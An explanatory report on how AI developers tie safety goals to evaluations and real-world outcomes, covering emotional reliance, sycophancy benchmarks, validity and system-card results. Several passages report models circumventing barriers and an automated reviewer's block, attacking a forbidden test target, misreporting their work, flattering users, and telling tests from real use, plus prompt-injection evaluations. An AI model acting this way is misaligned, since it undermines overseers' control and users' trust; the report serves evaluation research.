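# Linking AI safety goals to evaluations and to outcomes in deployment

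## What it means to link a safety goal to a test and to an outcome

Companies that build AI systems publish goals for how those systems should behave, for example that a chatbot should be honest, refuse to help someone build a weapon, and avoid making its users dependent on it. They test for these behaviours before releasing a model and monitor some of its real use afterwards. Linking a goal to a test and to an outcome means showing that the test measures what the goal describes, that a good test result goes with good behaviour once the public has the system, and that good behaviour makes a difference to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines the later part of this work as assessing whether measurements of a model reliably predict how AI systems will perform and affect outcomes in real settings. It describes this as difficult, especially for the most advanced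 models.

A safety goal must be stated so that a test could show that a system fails to meet it. A goal stated this way is called a safety property, and it names a way the system should or should not behave. "Our chatbot is responsible" is not a safety property, because no observation would clearly count against it. An evaluation is a planned test of a model or system, with fixed inputs or tasks and a scoring rule. A benchmark is an evaluation whose test items stay the same, so people can reuse it to compare models.

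### The chain, one step at a time

The path from a safety goal to its effect on people has seven steps: the stated goal, a definition, a test, a score, a forecast of behaviour in use, the observed behaviour, and the effect itself. For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published material on most of these steps for the goal that a chatbot should not foster unhealthy emotional dependence.

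OpenAI publishes its goals for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company announced that it had made one of these goals more explicit: the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with a new model in September 2026, includes a more specific version, that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. Both statements are targets that the models may not yet meet. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec usually describes behaviour a little ahead of what its models currently do. The company also intends the Spec to serve as a public list of what to evaluate.

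Before anyone can score a model for "unhealthy emotional dependence", someone has to decide which replies count as fostering it. OpenAI does this in a detailed guide that it calls a taxonomy. The guide distinguishes healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It also describes good and bad replies. In one published example, a user writes that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the reply OpenAI wants, the model is friendly but tells the user that it is there to add to what people offer and cannot replace them.

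Once the developer has a definition, it can build a test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced one called "Emotional Reliance not_unsafe", which checks that the model does not produce content forbidden by the company's policies on emotional dependence. OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it has since labelled test sets of this kind Challenging Prompts. Construct validity is the degree to which such a test measures the property it is named after.

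A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether each of the model's replies passes. In this test the grader is a language model, and the score is the share of replies that pass. OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate replies to difficult conversations, and they sometimes disagreed with one another. The score therefore depends on the prompts and the grader as well as on the model.

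The next step, the forecast, is the easiest to skip. Readers skip it when they assume that a model will fail in the same share of conversations as it did test cases. OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average production traffic, meaning the real conversations and tasks that users bring to a released system. The test consists of hard cases, so estimating the failure rate in use also requires knowing how often such cases come up and how the model handles easier ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which the developer takes the openings of past conversations, removes identifying details, has the unreleased model write the next reply and audits the result.

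After release, the developer can examine users' conversations with the model and estimate the behaviour rate, which is the share of conversations or responses that show a given unsafe behaviour. For emotional reliance, OpenAI estimates how often the model's replies fall short of its taxonomy. It separately estimates how many users and messages show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which it can detect only from what users type. Both estimates depend on software that has to find rare conversations among an enormous number of ordinary ones, and OpenAI cautions that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly.

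The last step is to measure the effect on people. Conversation logs alone cannot establish this, so researchers have to ask people or observe how their lives go. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study that followed chatbot users over time, asked participants to rate how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". It also asked about lost sleep, neglected tasks, failed attempts to cut down and hiding the extent of use from family or friends, very little of which a developer would see in transcripts.

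### What evaluations test

The emotional-reliance test measures what a model tends to do, while many of the best-known safety tests measure what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a propensity and the second a capability. The report surveys the evidence and was written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

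A capability evaluation tests for knowledge or skill, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level of the company's cybersecurity scale concerns capability. Given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Measuring how often it would do so unasked requires a propensity evaluation, such as OpenAI's tests of whether Astra stays within the scope a user has authorised. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that a demonstration that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task, or of whether the conditions in deployment would allow the harm to follow.

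Safeguard evaluations usually attack a model's protections to test whether someone could get around them. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks and with automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. In the second test, a model that faces a hundred attempts passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Such a result describes the worst case under attack, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get unsafe help.

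Safeguards also include components outside the model, such as filters and alerts, and a test of the model alone will miss their failures. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that assesses media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens in 2026. Its researchers opened new accounts, linked them to a parent's account, and held conversations of up to an hour about self-harm, eating problems and thoughts of suicide. None of these conversations triggered a notification to the parent, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*. Older accounts with weeks of relevant history did eventually produce alerts. Whether the parent was notified therefore depended on the age of the account, which is not a factor in a test that feeds single conversations to a model.

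Evaluators can pursue any of these questions with a benchmark or by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems search for weaknesses as an adversary would. Unlike a benchmark, red-teaming adapts to the system being tested. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, as Bengio and colleagues point out, particularly if it had little time or access. Their survey also lists field-testing, which examines a system's performance and impact in the setting where people use it. Of these methods, field-testing comes closest to measuring outcomes in deployment.

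Most developers report their results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. The card for Astra opens with the findings that OpenAI considers most important. It then covers training data in general terms, controls on the company's own use of the model, and test results by topic, from harmful requests and users under 18 to jailbreaks. OpenAI includes some unwelcome results, such as the finding that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers can also change a card after release. Within three weeks, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the original runs, and it added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Policies, graders and test sets change between cards, so two scores under the same heading may not measure the same thing.

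### Behaviour and outcome

Behaviour is what the system wrote or did, and an outcome is what happened to someone, or to something in the world, as a result. Many claims about "real-world safety" concern only behaviour. For example, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its updated model gave far fewer undesired replies in conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, but the announcement includes no measurement of whether any user became less dependent.

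A chatbot's behaviour can be good when the outcome for the user is bad, and vice versa. A chatbot might answer every message as its developer wishes while a lonely person talks to it for six hours a day and stops seeing friends. Another user might receive a clingy, manipulative reply, laugh at it and close the window. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI companions, contains evidence about both behaviour and users' states. A chatbot called Alaric tended to answer one participant with emotional support and expressions of care, which may have reinforced her reliance on their romantic relationship. These replies are behaviour, and anyone with the log can grade them. Another participant wrote of feeling sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. This is evidence about the participant's state, but it doesn't show that the chatbot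 caused the loneliness, which may well have come first and led the participant to the chatbot.

Cause is hardest to establish in a single case. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication before she died of complications of the illness. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* discusses the case alongside two studies. In one, 11 AI models endorsed users' positions far more often than a human would. In the other, models trained to sound warmer were more likely to endorse false beliefs. The article notes that neither study proves what caused her death. A study can show that a behaviour is common, and an experiment with people can show that it does harm on average, but a court would still have to decide what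 happened in her case.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They give three limitations of current testing. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to assess, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice question. Second, benchmark performance on its own is a poor guide to behaviour in use. Third, no set of tests made in advance can cover every way a system might fail. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

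Two of their examples bear on the second limitation. In one study, language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. This is good evidence that a benchmark can miss a serious difference between two models, but weaker evidence that only deployment could have revealed it, since the researchers found it by testing. In the other example, from medicine, models with strong benchmark results still produced unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The significance of this finding depends on how often they did so, because a high score doesn't rule out occasional failures, and a few bad responses among 300,000 would be a different finding from a few thousand.

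"Does not reliably predict" still allows for tests that predict some things fairly well, and the survey gives no overall figure for the size of the gap. The direction of the gap also varies, since tests can overstate how useful a system will be in practice or leave a dangerous behaviour unexamined.

Even records from deployed systems can fail to support a claim about safety. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes its examples from automated driving, lists several ways this can happen. The recorded event may not represent the ability in question, or the records may come from conditions unlike those the claim covers. Sometimes nobody has defined the occasions on which the event could have occurred, so a count of events cannot be converted into a rate. Chatbot developers face the same problem when they count harmful replies.

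### Who depends on the link

Developers need this link because they decide on releases partly from test results. If a score does not track behaviour in deployment, a company may release a model it should have held back, or spend months improving the score without any change that users notice. OpenAI has made emotional reliance part of the standard safety testing for its future models, so the quality of that test now matters for each release.

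Regulators have less information than developers and often have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. A published score helps them only if they know what it implies about use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a contributed piece on the policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the gap needs closing promptly. On October 14, 2026, eight US states filed separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that they are seeking civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. The states still have to prove their allegations, and a court will have to compare what OpenAI said about ChatGPT with what the product did and what happened to the people who used it.

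Users mostly have to rely on the company's assurances. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT for Teens would discourage overly personal relationships. TechRadar reports that Common Sense Media's researchers found the chatbot still responded as though it had feelings, preferences and moods. The finding is useful to a parent as evidence of how the chatbot behaves, but the parent wants to know whether their child is coming to depend on it.

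## Defining a safety property so that it can be measured

Parents who wonder whether a child is coming to depend on a chatbot have a broad idea of dependence, and their ideas may differ. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators can learn from social scientists how to make such ideas measurable. Social scientists have worked with concepts as loose as democracy, ideology and media bias for more than fifty years.

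### From a concept to a score

Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which also states what an observer would see if the thing were present. Measurement instruments are the means of scoring, such as instructions for graders and rules for adding up results. The measurements are the scores. For emotional reliance, "unhealthy dependence" is a background concept, OpenAI's taxonomy of good and bad replies is a systematised concept, and the company's test and its grader are measurement instruments.

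Wallach and colleagues' main example is measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. An evaluator first chooses which groups to cover, for instance women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then lists wordings that demean a group, such as comparing its members to animals or to a disease. A reply's score is the number of times these wordings occur in it. These choices exclude demeaning remarks about any other group, as well as common slurs unless someone adds them to the list. Members of the groups may also know of patterns that the evaluator has missed, such as calling disabled people "inspirational".

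The evaluator can introduce further errors when turning the definition into an instrument. Linguists, members of the groups and paid crowdworkers may count the wordings differently, and if the instructions are vague, they will rely on their own ideas of what is demeaning. Wallach and colleagues see this problem in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. Both gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one. A bug in the scoring program can also drop one of the wordings from the total.

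The evaluator then uses the instrument to score a sample of the chatbot's output. The score applies to the kind of conversation in the sample and may be wrong for other kinds. For example, replies to questions about history homework would be poor evidence of how the chatbot talks about disabled people when a user is angry with a disabled person.

Wallach and colleagues criticize AI researchers for often going straight from the background concept to the instrument. The definition then exists only in the prompts and the scoring rules, where people without technical training will struggle to find it or object to it. When two teams dispute a score, it is also hard to tell whether they defined the property differently or agree on the definition but made different mistakes in measuring it.

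### Four kinds of validity

A test's construct validity depends on the claim someone uses its score to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that the system can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. A safety test can likewise support a narrow claim without supporting a broad one. Evaluators check construct validity in several ways, four of which come up repeatedly in work on AI safety.

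Content validity is how fully a test covers the important parts of the property it is meant to measure. A jailbreak test that sends each harmful request in a single message has poor content validity as a test of resistance to jailbreaks in general, because an attacker can also spread a request over several turns. It may still be a good test of the narrower claim that the model resists those particular prompts.

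Two tests of the same property have convergent validity if they give similar results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models, giving each extra training on a particular kind of task, and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. For the models trained on general instructions, they compared two automated graders. One classifies replies as harmful or harmless, and the other checks whether the model complied with the request or refused it. Researchers use both measures to assess safety, but the results did not agree. This may be partly because the measures define safety differently. A reply that explains why a request is dangerous and points to sources of help is harmless, but a grader that checks only for refusals could mark it as a failure.

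A test also has to give different results for different properties, which is called discriminant validity. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice and yes/no questions began to answer everything in that format, so a request for dangerous information might get a single letter in reply. The grader marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter gives no dangerous information. The "harmfulness" score therefore partly measured whether the model could still write a coherent answer.

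Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts what people later observe in use. OpenAI's tests before an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model did not predict how sycophantic the model would be with users, and the company withdrew the update within days. Evaluators can establish predictive validity only by comparing test results with observations of the released system.

### Sycophancy under three definitions

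How researchers define sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree with them too readily, affects which behaviours they measure. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they covered by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through subtler means such as tone and omission. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with a checkable mistake. Only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities or status, such as quietly lowering the standard for their work.

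Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts disagreed about which behaviours are sycophantic. Most counted flattery and unwarranted praise, but they were divided over softening feedback and avoiding criticism, which a teacher might regard as ordinary tact.

Three published tests define sycophancy quite differently. In SycEval, the model answers questions in mathematics and medicine, and a simulated user then disputes the answer with increasing force, ending with a made-up citation. The harmful result, which SycEval calls regressive sycophancy, is a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. In an older test by Ethan Perez and colleagues, the user describes their background and beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The score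 is the share of answers that match the user's view, including any the model would have given without knowing that view. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It measures how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions. A separate part measures how often the model absolves people whom the forum judged to be in the wrong.

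Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran all three tests on the same three open models. They also tested earlier versions of each model, including the base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses for the base and final versions.

| Model | Version | SycEval: gives up a correct answer | Perez: matches the user's opinion | ELEPHANT: affirms the user |
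|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Base | 65.9 | 71.4 | 41.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Final | 42.6 | 91.7 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Base | 78.4 | 71.6 | 52.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Final | 67.9 | 93.5 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 59.0 | 72.1 | 47.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Final | 45.7 | 93.5 | 74.0 |

Among the final versions, OLMo 3 is the most sycophantic on SycEval and ELEPHANT and tied for the most sycophantic on the opinion test. The order of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 varies by test, but they are never more than about three percentage points apart. Three models are too few to establish whether the tests rank models in the same order.

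From base to final version, all three models became less sycophantic on SycEval and more sycophantic on the other two tests. If the tests measured a single tendency, the scores should have moved in the same direction. Some of the difference may come from the method, because base models often write incoherent text and Yang and colleagues had to prompt and filter them differently. But scores also moved in opposite directions later in training. In Tülu 3, the stages after instruction training lowered the SycEval score by 5.2 points and raised the opinion score by 8.7. Its developers could truthfully report that sycophancy had fallen or risen, depending on which test they chose.

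Benchmarks disagree in a similar way about commercial models, though the evidence is weaker. Ye and colleagues report that SycEval ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranks Gemini as the least. But Gemini is a family of models, and the research firm EMARKETER reports that the one ranked lowest on ELEPHANT was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten recent models' advice on conflicts at work and in private life, and found Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic. A company's place in an old ranking is therefore a poor guide to its current models, even within the same kind of conversation.

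Syco-bench allows a more direct comparison because its developer ran its four tests on the same models. The tests measure how far a model sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's position, favors ideas that the user claims as their own, and plays along with delusions. *PARROT* (2025), which introduces another sycophancy benchmark, reports that the correlations between the four are below 0.3, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A model's score on one test is therefore a poor guide to its scores on the others.

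This evidence suggests that "sycophancy" covers several tendencies, and that anyone who claims to have reduced it should name the one they measured. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 included changes designed to make it less sycophantic, which is compatible with Ye and colleagues' observation that the model still scored as substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

### Faults in the instruments

Two tests can also disagree because their prompts are worded differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined a finding from SycEval that models give in more often when the user objects before the model has answered than when the user objects afterwards. The early objections always named an alternative answer, while the milder of the later ones only told the model that it was wrong. When the researchers added an alternative answer to the later objections as well, the share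 of replies that matched the user's claim rose by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Naming an answer largely explained the apparent effect of timing, which reversed in three of the five set-ups tested once both early and later objections named one.

Even an instruction about format can affect the result. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction on how to write the answer out of the user's objection and into the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small model then gave in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. They changed the instruction's wording slightly when they moved it, and they tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Still, differences of this size could easily change which of two models looks more sycophantic.

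Other critics object to the definition itself. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, argue that ELEPHANT can penalise a model for ordinary kindness. They imagine a user who believes that the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated them for it. A good reply would correct the belief and show some sympathy, but a test that counts emotional validation as sycophancy would mark the sympathy as a fault. ELEPHANT partly guards against this by also scoring replies written by people, which shows whether a model validates users more than a person would. Pulipaka and colleagues prefer to score accuracy and sympathy separately. When they told models to put accuracy first, the models tended to become cold and dismissive, which a score for sycophancy alone would have recorded as an improvement.

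Researchers can test an instrument by comparing it with human judgement, but they seldom do. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its sample that used human raters, and those raters judged the model's overall performance rather than its sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a more careful approach, using a questionnaire developed over four studies for both human and automated raters. Models instructed to be very sycophantic scored higher on all three parts of the scale. This is a useful check, but extreme sycophancy is easier to recognise than the behaviour of an ordinary chatbot that is slightly too agreeable. One part of the scale, which measures excitement, was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot, so people do not dislike everything the scale counts as sycophancy.

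### Two reviews of benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest review of these problems, *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Then 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject.

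Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results, so in many of the others a small lead for one model could be due to chance.

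The reviewers' answers depended on judgement. For the 46 papers that two reviewers assessed, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any exact percentage. The review also covers benchmarks of all kinds, and only 8.1% of them concern alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

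Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, searched conference papers and preprints for safety benchmarks, meaning those concerned with reducing harm from AI, including bias and privacy as well as jailbreaks. They stopped at 210 because they had found no new kinds of problem after the first 160. Two of the researchers first compared their judgements on 10 benchmarks. The team then divided up the work, and a second person checked each assessment.

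They found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks, or 81%, test only for known risks that the designers specified in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk, and only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated. Developers need tests for known risks to find out whether an old fault has returned, but a good result does not show that the model is safe in general. Only 72 of the benchmarks state clearly which risks they cover.

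In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, so a model that is rude in ten replies could receive the same score as one that gives dangerous medical advice in ten. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity levels. Yu and colleagues also want evaluators to account for how often each type of request occurs in real use.

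They also found that 68% of the benchmarks use single, isolated exchanges. Such a benchmark cannot detect a model that gives sound advice at first but abandons it after the user complains for half an hour. It also cannot detect growing dependence, which takes more than one message to develop.

Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative rather than precise. Their reason for stopping at 210 supports the claim that they had found the main types of problem, but the proportions could differ in a larger sample. Still, 81% and 79% are large majorities, so moderate errors in the counts would not change the conclusion.

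### Safety scores and general capability

A safety benchmark might also have low discriminant validity because it mostly measures how capable a model is. Richard Ren and colleagues made this criticism of many safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. They took dozens of models' results on standard capability benchmarks and combined them into one capability score per model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that best accounts for the differences between models. They then calculated the correlation between this capability score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. A high correlation meant that a developer could expect a better safety result just by building a more capable model.

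A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. Some safety properties require capability, since a model that cannot tell a dangerous chemistry question from a harmless one cannot reliably refuse only the dangerous one. Newer models have also tended to receive both more general training and more safety training, so the two scores could rise together even if the test measures something distinct from capability. A low correlation does not show that a test is good, because random scores would not correlate with capability either. Checking the correlation is most useful for identifying benchmarks on which models may improve without work specifically on safety.

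Greater capability can also make a model less safe. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2, and so could help design weapons in ways that GPT-2 could not. Results from 2024 describe the models and benchmarks of that time, and a correlation may change as developers train newer models to do well on particular safety tests.

More recent work tries to separate capability from safety by measuring both in the same experiment. Bean and colleagues recommend that, if a test depends on some other skill, evaluators should measure that skill separately and adjust the score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues similarly measured their fine-tuned models' accuracy on the training task and the coherence of their writing, as well as harmfulness. In one of the models, the harmfulness score rose as the writing became less coherent. A developer who saw only that score might have trained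 the model to refuse dangerous requests, when the actual fault was its incoherent writing.

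## How developers assign tests to safety properties in their published documents

AI developers choose most of the tests that they report in their system cards, and they derive tests from safety goals in two ways. In the first, a developer starts with a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The developer decides how capable a model would have to be to contribute to that harm, tests whether the model has reached that level, and links the result to safeguards. In the second, a developer starts with a principle of good behaviour, such as honesty, and looks for situations in which a model might violate it. System cards often contain both kinds of test.

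### From a harm to a threshold

Developers set out the harm-based route in risk frameworks. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commits to identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. It then sets up procedures to detect when a model reaches one of these levels, and prepares the safeguards in advance. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. The company also has an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

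Google also uses a lower alert threshold as an early warning. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents, reports in its entry *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

Other developers set thresholds for different harms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Google and xAI assess a model's ability to manipulate people under their frameworks, but the lists from OpenAI and Anthropic do not include it.

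### From a principle to a test

OpenAI's rules for teenagers are an example of the principle-based route. OpenAI turns the Model Spec's principles for how models should behave with users under 18 into age-specific provisions in its safety policies. These provisions set stricter limits than those for adults in areas such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance. For instance, the model should not engage in romantic role-play with a user whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be a teenager, or present itself to that user as a substitute for real-world relationships. OpenAI then tests the model in six categories, using difficult examples derived from real conversations, and scores how well it keeps to these standards.

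The policy determines what the grader counts as a failure, so the same reply could pass under the adult rules and fail under the teenage ones. OpenAI also ran the teenage tests with its protections for under-18s in place, but ran its general safety tests on the model without system-level safeguards. Readers therefore can't use the two sets of scores to judge whether Astra is safer with teenagers than with adults.

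Anthropic's constitution, its counterpart to the Model Spec, describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests of honesty, user wellbeing and safety in agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with software tools. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is more compact and pairs each problem with a public benchmark and a rate. For example, xAI assesses the abuse of agents by how often the model complies with harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark.

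Developers can test one broad principle in several ways and get quite different results. OpenAI wants its models to respect limits on what they may do, and it used three tests to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model met a barrier during office work, such as a message denying it access, and Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, an automated reviewer had just blocked one of the model's commands, and Sol tried to circumvent the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

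The third test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier target, which they had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test system. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. The first result shows that Astra does not always respect restrictions, but the second and third results alone would suggest that it does. OpenAI notes that the first result mainly concerns low-stakes situations and that safeguards would plausibly stop many of the attempts.

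### Six properties in one system card

The table covers six safety properties in OpenAI's system card for Astra. The last column shows whether OpenAI reports a measurement from deployment in addition to the test.

| Property and goal | Test | Metric | Threshold | Measurement from deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance: the model does not present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships | Difficult examples derived from real conversations | How well replies keep to the standards for teenagers | None given | None |
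| Factual accuracy: the model does not make false claims | Conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged an error | Share of replies with any error, and share that repeat the flagged error | None given | None, though the prompts come from real use |
| Respect for restrictions: the model does not get around limits on its work | Office tasks in which the model meets a barrier | Share of runs in which it tries to get around the barrier | None given | No live rate, but a replay of 54,218 past coding tasks from inside OpenAI |
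| Honesty about its work: the model does not misreport what it did | Coding tasks selected to elicit false reports | Share of runs with a misleading final reply | None given | No live rate, but the same replay also covers deception |
| Resistance to planted instructions: the model does not obey commands hidden in web pages or files | 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | None given | None |
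| Biological risk: the model cannot give novices meaningful help with a known severe threat | Four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Percentage correct, compared with experts | 31%, 54%, 80% and 36.4% | None |

Only the biological property has a published threshold. For the others, OpenAI mostly compares Astra with Sol. On the 1,810 planted-instruction attacks, for example, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but the comparison does not show whether 8.5% is low enough for an agent that can read someone's email and spend their money. OpenAI does apply some internal standard, since it requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them widely.

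The last column has gaps partly because OpenAI published the card on the day it released Astra, when there was no public use to measure. It could still have reported rates for Sol, which was already in use. Its separate figures from October 2025 on emotional reliance show that it can estimate such rates. The closest substitute in the card is the replay, which produced 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour from Astra, compared with 73 from Sol. OpenAI regards this mainly as evidence about use within the company, because outside customers bring different tasks.

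### From test scores to release conditions

OpenAI's decision about Astra's biological capabilities involved several inconclusive results. A model reaches the company's "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially know-how that scientists rarely write down. So it ran four tests of this skill, most of which ask the model to work out what went wrong in an experiment.

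OpenAI based the indicative thresholds on experts' scores on the same questions. For three tests, it used a score that roughly one expert in five would exceed. For the test of unwritten know-how, it used the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. The table gives Astra's results as percentages.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's reported score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
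|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Unwritten know-how | 60 | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, so a low score may reflect refusals instead of ignorance. The last column therefore counts refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows. In the test of unwritten know-how, this adjustment added the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60 and moved Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. Astra exceeded two of the four thresholds without the adjustment and three with it.

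SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, instead excluded the questions that Astra refused and calculated that a pre-release version scored 57.8% on the virology test. The choice of method determines the conclusion for unwritten know-how but not for virology, where all three methods put Astra far above the 31% threshold.

OpenAI believes that two of the three tests with high scores may be saturated, meaning models now score too well for the test to distinguish between them. It also says that laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion. It therefore classified Astra as High as a precaution. Anthropic took the same approach in 2025. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help covered by its ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with those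 safeguards.

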